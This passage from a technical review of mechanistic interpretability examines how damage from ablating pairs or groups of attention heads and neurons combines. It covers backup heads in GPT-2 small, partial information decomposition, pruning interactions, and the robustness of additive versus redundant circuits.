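| Passive overlap (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Stays at 1 | 0 |
| Active backup | 0 | 0 | 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Stays at 0.5 | 0 |

Recording B's output in both runs shows only whether it changed. Freezing B's output directly tests whether the change helped. Freezing the LayerNorm scale, as described earlier, is a separate control.

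When Gong and colleagues ablated the three primaries and froze the eight documented backups, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This makes it possible to divide up the conditional damage from the backups. With $m(S)$ as the logit difference when the primaries $S$ are missing and $B$ as the set of backups,

$D(B \mid S) = [\,m(S) - m(S, B \text{ frozen})\,] + [\,m(S, B \text{ frozen}) - m(S \cup B)\,]$

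The left side is 1.02 and the first bracket is 0.57, which leaves 0.45 for what the backups were already writing. Ablating the backups in the intact model lowers performance by 0.30. The interaction between the two groups is 0.72, so about four fifths of it (0.57) is active. The remaining 0.15 could come from rescaling or from other components. This division is approximate because it combines two experiments. The comparison with random heads is also noisy, since freezing eight random heads lowered performance by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

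The architecture limits which backups can respond to an ablation. Heads in the same layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so ablating L9H9 or L9H6 cannot change the outputs of L9H0 and L9H7. Ablating the third primary cannot change them either, because it is in a later layer. This fits the very small interactions of L9H0 and L9H7 with the primaries (0.01 and 0.03). Neurons in the same MLP have the same limit, so they can overlap but not actively compensate for one another.

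The backups that respond do so gradually. Gong and colleagues scaled down the primaries' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured the average damage from ablating one backup at each step. The damage rose almost linearly, from 0.047 with the primaries intact to 0.104 with them fully ablated. Calling these heads dormant therefore exaggerates how much they change. A gradual response is also easier to detect, because it would show up in the second derivatives used to screen pairs, even in the intact model.

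The same test could show whether MLP2 actively compensates for the loss of MLP1 in the greater-than circuit or only overlaps with it. Ablating MLP1 alone lowers the measure by 0.37. If the drop stays the same when MLP2 is frozen at its intact output during the ablation, the two layers only overlap. If the drop grows to about 0.59, active compensation by MLP2 accounts for the whole interaction.

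## Synergy in information theory compared with synergy under ablation

In information theory, synergy and redundancy describe what the activations of two components reveal about a third variable, and estimating them requires no ablation. In simple cases they predict the results of a pair ablation, but the terms are reversed. Informational redundancy tends to produce superadditive damage, which several authors call synergy, and informational synergy tends to produce subadditive damage.

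### Splitting information into four parts

The mutual information between two variables is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides 1 bit. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that two sources, $A$ and $B$, provide about a target $Y$ into four parts. Redundant information is available from either source. Each source can also have unique information, which the other lacks. Synergistic information is available only from both sources together. This partial information decomposition (PID) has to satisfy three equations:

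$I(Y;A,B) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_A + \text{Unq}_B + \text{Syn}$

$I(Y;A) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_A$

$I(Y;B) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_B$

Data can supply the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right, so one of them needs a separate definition. Williams and Beer define redundancy as

$\text{Red} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min\{I(Y{=}y;A),\; I(Y{=}y;B)\}$

where $I(Y{=}y;A)$ is the average amount by which knowing $A$ reduces the surprise of outcome $y$.

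Two examples show the extremes. In both, $Y$ is a fair bit.

- **Copied bit.** $A$ and $B$ are both copies of $Y$. Each source provides 1 bit, and so do both together, so all the information is redundant.
- **XOR.** $A$ and $B$ are independent fair bits, and $Y$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only one of them leaves $Y$ as uncertain as before, so each source provides 0 bits. Together they provide 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

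The results for intermediate cases depend more on the definition. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent bits and the target is the pair $(A, B)$. Each source provides 1 bit about every outcome, so the formula gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the sources share no information. It also gives 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. Yet if a circuit uses $A$ for one answer and $B$ for another, the damage from ablating both is the sum of the damages from ablating each. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) keeps the four parts but measures redundancy differently.

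### Ablating a copied bit and an XOR

In a simple example, each bit is coded as +1 or −1, and a circuit outputs a number whose sign is its answer. The circuit's performance is the output multiplied by the correct answer, averaged over all inputs, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ablation sets a source to 0, its average value. The effect on performance depends on how the circuit uses the two sources.

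| Sources | How the circuit gets its answer | Damage from A | Damage from B | Joint damage | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | Either copy is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Copied bit | Takes the average of $A$ and $B$ as they stand, giving half weight to each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied bit | Uses only A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied bit | Needs both copies to pass a threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
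| XOR | Compares A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| XOR | Uses a third component that already holds the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The circuit in the first row behaves like the earlier OR circuit because either copy supplies the answer. This explains the usual link between redundancy and superadditive damage. The next three circuits have exactly the same redundant information, but their damage is additive or subadditive.

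The inference from synergy is safer. If a circuit computing an XOR has no other source for the answer, its ratio on this measure must be 0.5, however it combines the two bits. Ablating one source leaves only a bit that is unrelated to the answer, so performance falls to chance. Ablating the other source as well can't lower the average further. When the bits are coded as 0 and 1, a single input can still have a ratio of 0, as with the XOR gate described earlier, but averaging performance over the four inputs gives 0.5.

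### Information that a model does not use

The rows in which the circuit does not use a source are the main obstacle to replacing ablation with PID. A neuron may carry information about the answer only because it responds to the same words as the neurons that produce the answer. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between what a new model could learn from a set of features and what the existing model uses.

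Mechanistic Validity's *A08 — Partial Information Decomposition*, a page in an online collection of circuit tests, infers the effects of ablation directly from PID. It treats high redundancy between two heads as a sign of backup and high synergy as a sign that ablating either head will break the circuit. However, it warns that PID cannot establish causal direction and that the result is sensitive to the choice of target.

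The example command also uses only 40 prompts, which is too few for the test's default settings. By default, the test sorts each head's activations into eight bins, so a pair has 64 possible combinations. If the two heads' activations are unrelated, most of the combinations that occur will contain a single prompt. The pair will then seem to determine the answer even if its activations are unrelated to the answer, and much of this false information will count as synergy.

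### A synergistic core in the middle layers

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* applies an extension of PID to attention heads over time. While a model generates a 100-token response, the researchers record the length of each head's output vector at every token. For every pair of heads, they estimate how much information the two lengths at one token provide about the two at the next. The extension divides this information into 16 parts, because each of the four types at one token can become any of the four at the next. Information that is synergistic at both tokens counts as the pair's synergy, and information that is redundant at both as its redundancy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that the method uses pairs because a full decomposition over all the heads would be intractable.

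The researchers average each head's synergy and redundancy over all the pairs that include it, rank the heads on both, and subtract one rank from the other. On 60 prompts ranging from grammar correction to creative writing, the most synergistic heads were in the middle layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and the most redundant were in the early and late layers. DeepSeek V2 Lite had the same pattern among its experts, separate MLPs from which the model selects a few for each token. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

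The researchers then tested whether the ranking predicts damage:

- They ablated heads (or experts) in order, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the KL divergence with that from five random orders. The synergistic order did more damage in all four models.
- They added random noise to the weights of the 25% most synergistic heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell more than when they added noise to random heads, and noise in the most redundant heads did the least harm.

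The paper plots these results but gives effect sizes only for a training experiment. When reinforcement learning updated only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training the most synergistic half gave MATH accuracy about 1.4 standard deviations higher than training a random half and about 5.0 higher than training the most redundant half. Each condition had only five runs, so these effect sizes are imprecise. Supervised training showed no significant difference.

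All these interventions act on ranked groups of heads. The study never compares the damage from ablating a pair of heads with the damage from ablating each head alone, so it does not test whether any pair is additive. Ablating one group can do more damage than ablating another because its heads matter more individually. If the synergistic heads depended on one another as in the XOR circuit, their joint damage would be less than the sum of their single damages. Layer position could also explain part of the result, since the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers and the random heads are not. Random heads drawn from the same layers would be a better control.

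The weak effect of noise in the redundant heads is not clear evidence that they back one another up. If they did so for something the model needs for mathematics, disrupting them all together should do serious damage. The effect may have been weak because further copies exist outside the group, because the noise was too weak to hide the signal, or because the task did not need the shared information.

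The link with pair ablations is even less certain because the method measures information about the heads' future activity, not about the model's answer. The recorded length might not distinguish "Mary" from "John", since a head could write vectors of the same length when it copies either name. The researchers acknowledge that using the length is a simplification and that they did not apply the method to ordinary MLP layers. To test the link, a researcher could estimate each pair's synergy and redundancy about the logit difference, ablate the same pairs, and check whether the estimates predict the interaction terms.

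### How synergy and redundancy can cancel

Two components can carry redundant and synergistic information at the same time. Suppose a circuit has to give two independent binary answers. Neurons A and B both carry a copy of the first answer. Each also carries one of two further bits whose XOR is the second answer, so each neuron needs four activation levels to carry its two bits. The circuit can read the first answer from either neuron but needs both for the second.

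| Output | Damage from A | Damage from B | Joint damage | Interaction term | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Second answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both answers added | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The total damage is exactly additive, even though any one of the neurons is enough for one answer and all of them are needed for the other.

The same cancellation affects interaction information, an older measure that Williams and Beer show equals synergy minus redundancy. In one of their examples, two sources have half a bit of synergy and half a bit of redundancy, so the measure is 0. With three sources, it is +1 bit both for three copies of a bit, which are purely redundant, and for a three-way XOR, which is purely synergistic. Similarly, the three-neuron OR and AND circuits described earlier both have a third-order term of 1.

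A negative value is ambiguous too, because it means only that redundancy exceeds synergy, not that there is no synergy, as *Multivariate information measures* (2011) points out. This probably also applies to *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), which found a negative score for every triple of attention heads it scored and interpreted this as redundancy. Its scores also come from activations, not ablations.

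Aghilar and colleagues prove that pair scores can fail even when there is no redundancy to cancel the synergy. In a three-way XOR, knowing any two bits does not help predict the answer without the third. Some standard interaction scores therefore give every pair 0. Others average over cases with and without the third bit, and give each pair either +1/4 or −1/4, depending on the correct answer for that input. The researchers do not claim that pair scores always fail, and a third-order score would detect this interaction.

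A pair ablation starting from the intact circuit would also detect the dependence. In their example, the expected squared error is 0 when all three bits are present and 1/2 when any are missing. Removing one bit therefore does the same damage as removing two, 1/2, which gives each pair a ratio of 0.5. Which other components are present can thus determine whether a pair score detects the dependence.

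### Separate scores for 45 pairs of heads

Aghilar and colleagues measure each pair's interaction in many contexts, where a context specifies which other components are present. They record the largest subadditive interaction as the pair's synergy, $S$, and the largest superadditive one as its redundancy, $R$. These names follow usage in information theory, so $S - R$ has the opposite sign to the interaction term.

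They applied the method to 10 heads from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, using mean ablation and measuring the logit difference. They tested all 1,024 subsets of the heads, so each of the 45 pairs had 256 contexts. $S$ was larger than $R$ in 35 pairs and smaller in 10.

| Types of head | Pairs | Mean $S$ | Mean $R$ | $S - R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.380 |
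| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.282 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 | 0.037 |
| Induction and name mover | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 | −0.002 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 | −0.226 |

The paper reports that L5H5 (induction) and L7H3 (S-inhibition) are the most synergistic pair, with $S - R$ of about +0.193. If the averages in the table are right, this can't be the maximum, because the single pair of an induction head and a previous-token head has 0.282. The most redundant pair is L5H5 and the duplicate-token head L3H0, at −0.226. Both heads help detect the repeated name, so it is plausible that they back each other up. The synergy between induction and S-inhibition heads is consistent with the subadditive damage described earlier for heads that pass information to one another.

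A single number would be most misleading for the induction and name-mover heads. Their average $S - R$ is almost 0, but $S$ and $R$ are both about 0.2, nearly as large as the redundancy of the most redundant pair. These values do not prove that any of the three pairs has a synergy ratio of 1 in the intact model, because they are averages over the pairs, and $S$ and $R$ are maxima that can come from different contexts. Their difference is therefore not an interaction measured in any one model. Taking the maximum of 256 values also exaggerates noise, so even an additive pair could appear to have some synergy and some redundancy.

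A synergy ratio near 1 therefore means only that the pair's interactions are small or roughly cancel for one output measure, one set of prompts and one state of the other components. Measuring separate parts of the output would reveal the cancellation in the circuit with two answers. Repeating the pair test after ablating other components would show whether the interaction changes with context, as it seems to for some of the heads.

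For neurons, Yavuz's data already allow the second check because they include each pair with all 1,024 combinations of the other ten neurons. For the capital-city neurons, the nearly perfect additive fit leaves little room for strong interactions that appear only in some contexts. The fit does not rule out opposite interactions in different parts of the output, because he measured only the difference between two logits.

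## What additive damage implies about robustness

If the damages from removing a group of neurons add, removing one neuron causes only that neuron's share of the damage, and no other neuron compensates for the loss. Whether the behaviour survives depends on how many neurons contribute and how much of their signal the model can lose and still produce the behaviour.

### Random losses in three designs

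Suppose a circuit has twelve neurons, and each one fails independently with probability 0.05.

- In the additive design, each neuron supplies a twelfth of the signal. On average, 95% of the signal remains.
- In the all-or-nothing design, the signal passes only if all twelve neurons work. The chance of this is $0.95^{12}$, or 0.54.
- In the backup design, the signal passes through six stages, and either of two interchangeable neurons is enough for each stage. A stage fails with probability $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, so all six work with probability $(1 - 0.0025)^6$, or 0.985.

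The additive design's figure is an average amount of signal, while the other two are probabilities, so comparing them requires knowing how much signal the behaviour can lose.

| Design | Probability that the behaviour survives |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.540 |
| Additive, no neuron to spare | 0.540 |
| Additive, one neuron to spare | 0.882 |
| Additive, two neurons to spare | 0.980 |
| Additive, three neurons to spare | 0.998 |
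| Backup | 0.985 |

An additive group that needs all of its signal is as fragile as the all-or-nothing design, but one that can lose a quarter of its signal is safer than the backup design. In the earlier example, where the margin is 2.0 and neurons contribute 0.3 each, the answer doesn't change if any six neurons are lost. The chance of losing seven or more is about 1 in 2 million.

More contributors make the outcome less variable. If neuron $i$ supplies a share $a_i$ of the signal and fails with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the lost share is

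$\sqrt{p(1-p)\sum_i a_i^2}$

If the neurons supply equal shares of the signal, this is 22% with one neuron, 6% with twelve and 2% with 100. If one of twelve neurons supplies half the signal and the others split the rest, it is 11%, about the same as for four equal neurons.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If the two neurons in each stage of the backup design always failed together, the design's chance of survival would fall to $0.95^6$, or 0.74.

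A synergy ratio does not measure robustness. Kendiukhov links the subadditive damage in Geneformer to the finding that researchers can often prune much of a network without harming it. But the all-or-nothing design, which fails if it loses any one part, is also subadditive, with a pair ratio of 0.5.

Random removal in real models causes a gradual decline. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated random "attention neurons", the individual numbers that heads compute before their output matrix. Zeroing half of them in Mistral 7B lowered its next-token prediction accuracy from 60% to 48%, and zeroing 90% lowered it to 10%. Most correct predictions therefore don't need every attention neuron, but additive contributions and backups could both explain this. Replacing half the activations with wrong values, taken from random or generated text,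 did much more damage than zeroing them, lowering accuracy to between 18% and 27%.

### Pruning by single scores

If damages add, the least harmful set of $k$ components to prune is simply the $k$ components with the smallest single damages. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) states the condition for pruning individual weights: their scores sum to the joint change in loss only to first order. Including the second-order terms, the change from pruning a set $A$ is approximately

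$\Delta L \approx -\sum_{w \in A} w\,\dfrac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \dfrac{1}{2}\sum_{w,w' \in A} w\,w'\,\dfrac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w\,\partial w'}$

The first sum contains the single scores. The terms with two different weights are interactions, which a ranking by those scores ignores.

*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such interactions matter when pruning whole layers. The study divided four models into groups of mostly two layers, removed every combination of groups up to a maximum size, and recorded the rise in loss. The table gives the average gap between the rise from removing groups together and the sum of the rises from removing each alone, as a share of the average rise from removing them together.

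| Model | Two groups removed | Largest number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 50% (six groups) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 31% (six groups) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 25% (six groups) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 22% (four groups) |

Adding the single damages predicted the joint damage better in some models than in others, and became less accurate as the damage increased. Removing the four groups that did the least damage individually gave a perplexity 33% above that of the best possible choice in Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it in Gemma. Groups that did little damage individually tended to be close together in depth, and removing neighbouring groups usually did more damage than the sum of their single damages. This remained true when Su and colleagues replaced each removed layer with its average update. The curvature of the loss may still account for some of the excess, because neighbouring layers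 could have similar effects on the logits.

Adding pair interactions to the scores made the choice of which groups to remove far worse. The sets that scored best had perplexities 189 to 226,000 times that of the truly best set. This happened because the model has a few critical groups, and removing any one of them ruins it. Suppose removing one of four such groups raises the loss by 5, and removing more raises it no further. Each of the six pairs then has an interaction of −5. The single and pair terms predict a change of 20 − 30 = −10 for removing all four, which looks like an improvement even though the loss actually rises by 5. A greedy search that measured the actual loss of each pruned model avoided this problem and found the best set in 13 of 20 cases.

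The best set to prune also depends on whether the model is repaired afterwards. When at least four groups were removed without repair, the best choice always split them into separate runs. When Su and colleagues fitted a linear map to replace each run, the best choice was usually a single block or a block plus one other run. The map absorbed much of the interaction between neighbours.

The pruning objective can create interactions between neurons or heads even if their effects on the logits add. *CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) prunes attention heads together with groups of MLP neurons. It ablates each unit once, saves the change in all the logits, and uses the Fisher matrix to predict the KL divergence from removing several units. The prediction assumes that the logit changes add, so its interaction terms represent the curvature of KL divergence, not backup between units.

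The interaction terms still improved pruning. At 30% pruning, with the split between heads and MLPs held fixed, adding them to the single scores lowered perplexity by 8.2. Removing units with small single damages but large interaction terms also harmed performance more than removing matched units with small interaction terms in 19 of 20 comparisons, by up to 23.7 percentage points. A ranking by single KL divergences can therefore fail even without backups, but saving the logit changes from the same ablations corrects part of the error.

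### Removing an unwanted behaviour

Removing a behaviour carried by additive neurons requires ablating enough of them to cancel the model's margin. Zeroing Yavuz's 12 capital-city neurons reduced the margin by only 27%. If the effects kept adding, eliminating the margin would take about 44 neurons of the same average strength. Ablating that many would probably also impair answers to other questions, since zeroing the 12 had nearly as large an effect on new capitals.

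Even when ablation removes the right answer, the expected answer may not replace it. For the two-step questions, Yavuz selected separate groups of 12 neurons for zero ablation. Zeroing them in Qwen3-1.7B left the right answer unchanged on three of 11 questions. On a question about the birthplace of the *Mona Lisa*'s painter, it changed the answer from "Italy" to "France" rather than to the intermediate answer, "Leonardo".

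The number of neurons required varies greatly between behaviours. Removing six neurons disrupts most of the predictions after "an" that Shilov and colleagues studied, but has little effect on some fixed phrases, such as "to give you an", which usually continues with "example". The model presumably has another way to complete these phrases. The researchers also found communities of up to 128 neurons, but only 10.3% of new prompts had at least one layer whose contribution a community could explain, and only 3.3% had at least twelve such layers. Small groups are therefore convenient targets for some behaviours, but many others may be spread over more neurons.

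Shilov and colleagues found eight neurons in two layers of Llama-3.1-8B that were necessary and sufficient within those layers for various addition prompts. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that a model needed about 1% of its neurons to answer 80% of addition prompts correctly when all the others were ablated. The second test is much stricter because it removes neurons from every layer.

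That work also found that roughly 700 of the top 4,587 neurons could account for 80% of their combined direct effect. If those effects add, removing a random 15% of the neurons would reduce the direct effect by about 15%, while removing the strongest 15% would reduce it by 80%. A circuit's tolerance of random losses is therefore weak evidence that it would tolerate deliberate removal of its strongest neurons.

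### When small subsets look harmless

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report the strongest evidence against extrapolating from small subsets. They added noise to a model's input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and zeroed the highest-ranked ones until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, this took four units, and the researchers then tested every subset of the four.

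The damage in the table is the rise in the logarithm of perplexity, which started at 17.9.

| Units zeroed | Perplexity | Damage | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 1 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 0.06 to 0.09 | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 0.24 to 0.33 | 3.9 to 4.5 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.4 | 126 |

None of the six pairs has an interaction above 0.04, or about 0.3% of the final damage, so a researcher who tested only pairs could dismiss these interactions as too small to matter. But the four-way term, calculated with the inclusion–exclusion formula, is 10.6, which is 93% of the final damage.

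The curvature of the loss is unlikely to explain this. The loss is convex in the logits, and a change in the logits can raise it no faster than the change raises other tokens' logits relative to the correct token's. If the units' effects on the logits were additive, the jump in loss from zeroing three units to zeroing four would require each unit to cause a relative shift of about 11 logits on average. But zeroing any one of them alone raises the loss by at most 0.03.

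But these units seem to be coordinates of the MLP's output rather than MLP neurons in the usual sense. They are in the down-projection, the matrix that converts neuron activations into that output, and every neuron in the layer contributes to each of them. Qin and colleagues also zeroed highly ranked units in the gate and up-projections, which compute the two factors of a neuron's activation. Zeroing either factor zeroes the neuron. In the same model, perplexity rose to 74 with 10 units zeroed, 78 with 100 and 307 with 1,000. The damage was large, but there was no comparable collapse.

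Qin and colleagues interpret the collapse as the failure of a tightly coupled circuit. The four coordinates may instead supply a constant signal, with any one of them enough to keep later layers working. The results were almost identical in 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision, which rules out rounding errors as the cause but not a constant signal. Mean ablation would test the constant-signal explanation.

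Similar collapses occur in models that process images. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that masking as few as four neurons in the language part of LLaVA-1.5-7b can produce repetitive or empty answers. That result alone does not distinguish additive damage from backup.

### Compensation outside the tested set

Even if ablation damage is additive for every subset of a circuit, components outside the circuit may compensate for its loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this compensation comes from "counterweights", later components that oppose a signal even before any ablation.

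They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the core's signal in steps instead of simply removing it. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the signal as it is, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct answer, and found an approximately straight line:

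$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights.

Like anti-erasure, this protects the output, but it also lowers the intact margin. Suppose the core contributes 1 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts 0.3 in response. Losing the core then lowers the margin by only 0.7, but the intact margin is 0.3 lower than it would be without the counterweight. A researcher who selects neurons because ablating them hurts the output would leave out the counterweight.

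The response was linear only for doses between −1 and 1, and levelled off under stronger interventions. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that the dose from zero ablation varies between prompts, since it depends on the neuron's normal activations. Two neurons could therefore look additive for small changes and interact for larger ones, even in the same model and task.

### Changed inputs

Robustness to lost neurons is different from robustness to changed inputs. In a small informal experiment, a data scientist gave Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat a list of four fruits, "Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango", followed by a count that named three of them, and the model had to supply the fourth. The clean prompt counted Peach, Orange and Grape, so the answer was "Mango". The corrupted prompt replaced Orange with Mango in the count, which changed the answer to "Orange".

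| Prompt | Logit of "Mango" minus "Orange" | After zeroing attention in layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.35 | About 8.7 |
| Corrupted | −10.72 | 0.08 |

Removing the 16 attention heads in layer 12 left the model with 92.6% of its preference for the right answer on the clean prompt but none of it on the corrupted prompt, so the same heads were nearly redundant for one input and necessary for another.

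The apparent redundancy may have come from two strategies that happened to give the same answer on the clean prompt. The list contains the phrase "Grape and Mango", so a mechanism that copies what followed "Grape and" gives the right answer there. On the corrupted prompt, copying gives the wrong answer, and the model has to identify which fruit is missing.

In the patching test, copying this layer's attention output from the clean run into the corrupted run restored 79.9% of the difference between the two runs, which supports a role for the layer. Copying head 4 or head 9 alone restored 17.2%, while copying both restored 74.8%. The joint effect was more than twice the sum of the separate effects, as if the two heads formed an AND gate.

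The experiment ablated a whole attention layer instead of neurons, using one model and one pair of prompts. Its author also warned that the findings might be wrong. The experiment is best read as a demonstration that redundancy can depend on the input, and it does not show how often this happens.

### Why training might produce redundant contributors

Dropout is the most obvious explanation. When it disables some activations, it usually scales up the rest to keep the average signal constant. If neuron $i$ contributes $a_i$ to a total of 1 and dropout disables it with probability $p$, the variance of the total is

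$\dfrac{p}{1-p}\sum_i a_i^2$

Under dropout, an output split equally among twelve neurons has a twelfth of the variance it would have if one neuron produced all of it. Dropout therefore favors additive redundancy as well as backup. It can't be necessary for compensation, since the Hydra effect also occurs in models trained without it, but it could still increase redundancy in models trained with it.

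Many small training updates could also spread a function across neurons. Suppose twelve neurons make contributions $a_i$ that should sum to 1, and the training error is $(1 - \sum_i a_i)^2/2$. The gradient is the same for every $a_i$, so if they all start at 0, they grow together until each equals 1/12. The error is then zero, so training stops and the signal stays spread across all twelve neurons.

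Real neurons may not grow this evenly. Each has weights that read from the residual stream and weights that write to it, and the gradient for one set grows with the size of the other. A neuron that starts slightly ahead can therefore grow faster and take a larger share. We can conclude from the argument that additive redundancy can arise without dropout, but not how much of it to expect in a language model.

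Third, later layers may reinforce a direction that earlier layers have already written. If so, ablating an early neuron would also weaken the later ones that respond to it, so pairs from different layers should be subadditive. Yavuz's two-step groups fit this prediction, but his capital-city neurons were almost exactly additive even though they came from two layers.

Ahmad and colleagues found that components in different layers can reinforce each other as well as oppose each other. The 16 responsive components that were not counterweights strengthened the core's signal. The proportions of reinforcing and opposing components may not be typical, because the team chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. They also measured only finished models, so their results can't show how the components developed.

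Repeating the pair ablations on training checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations. If small updates spread the work evenly, the neurons' contributions should rise together and remain additive. If later layers reinforce earlier ones, the later neurons should start contributing after the earlier ones, and the damage from ablating pairs should become subadditive as they do.
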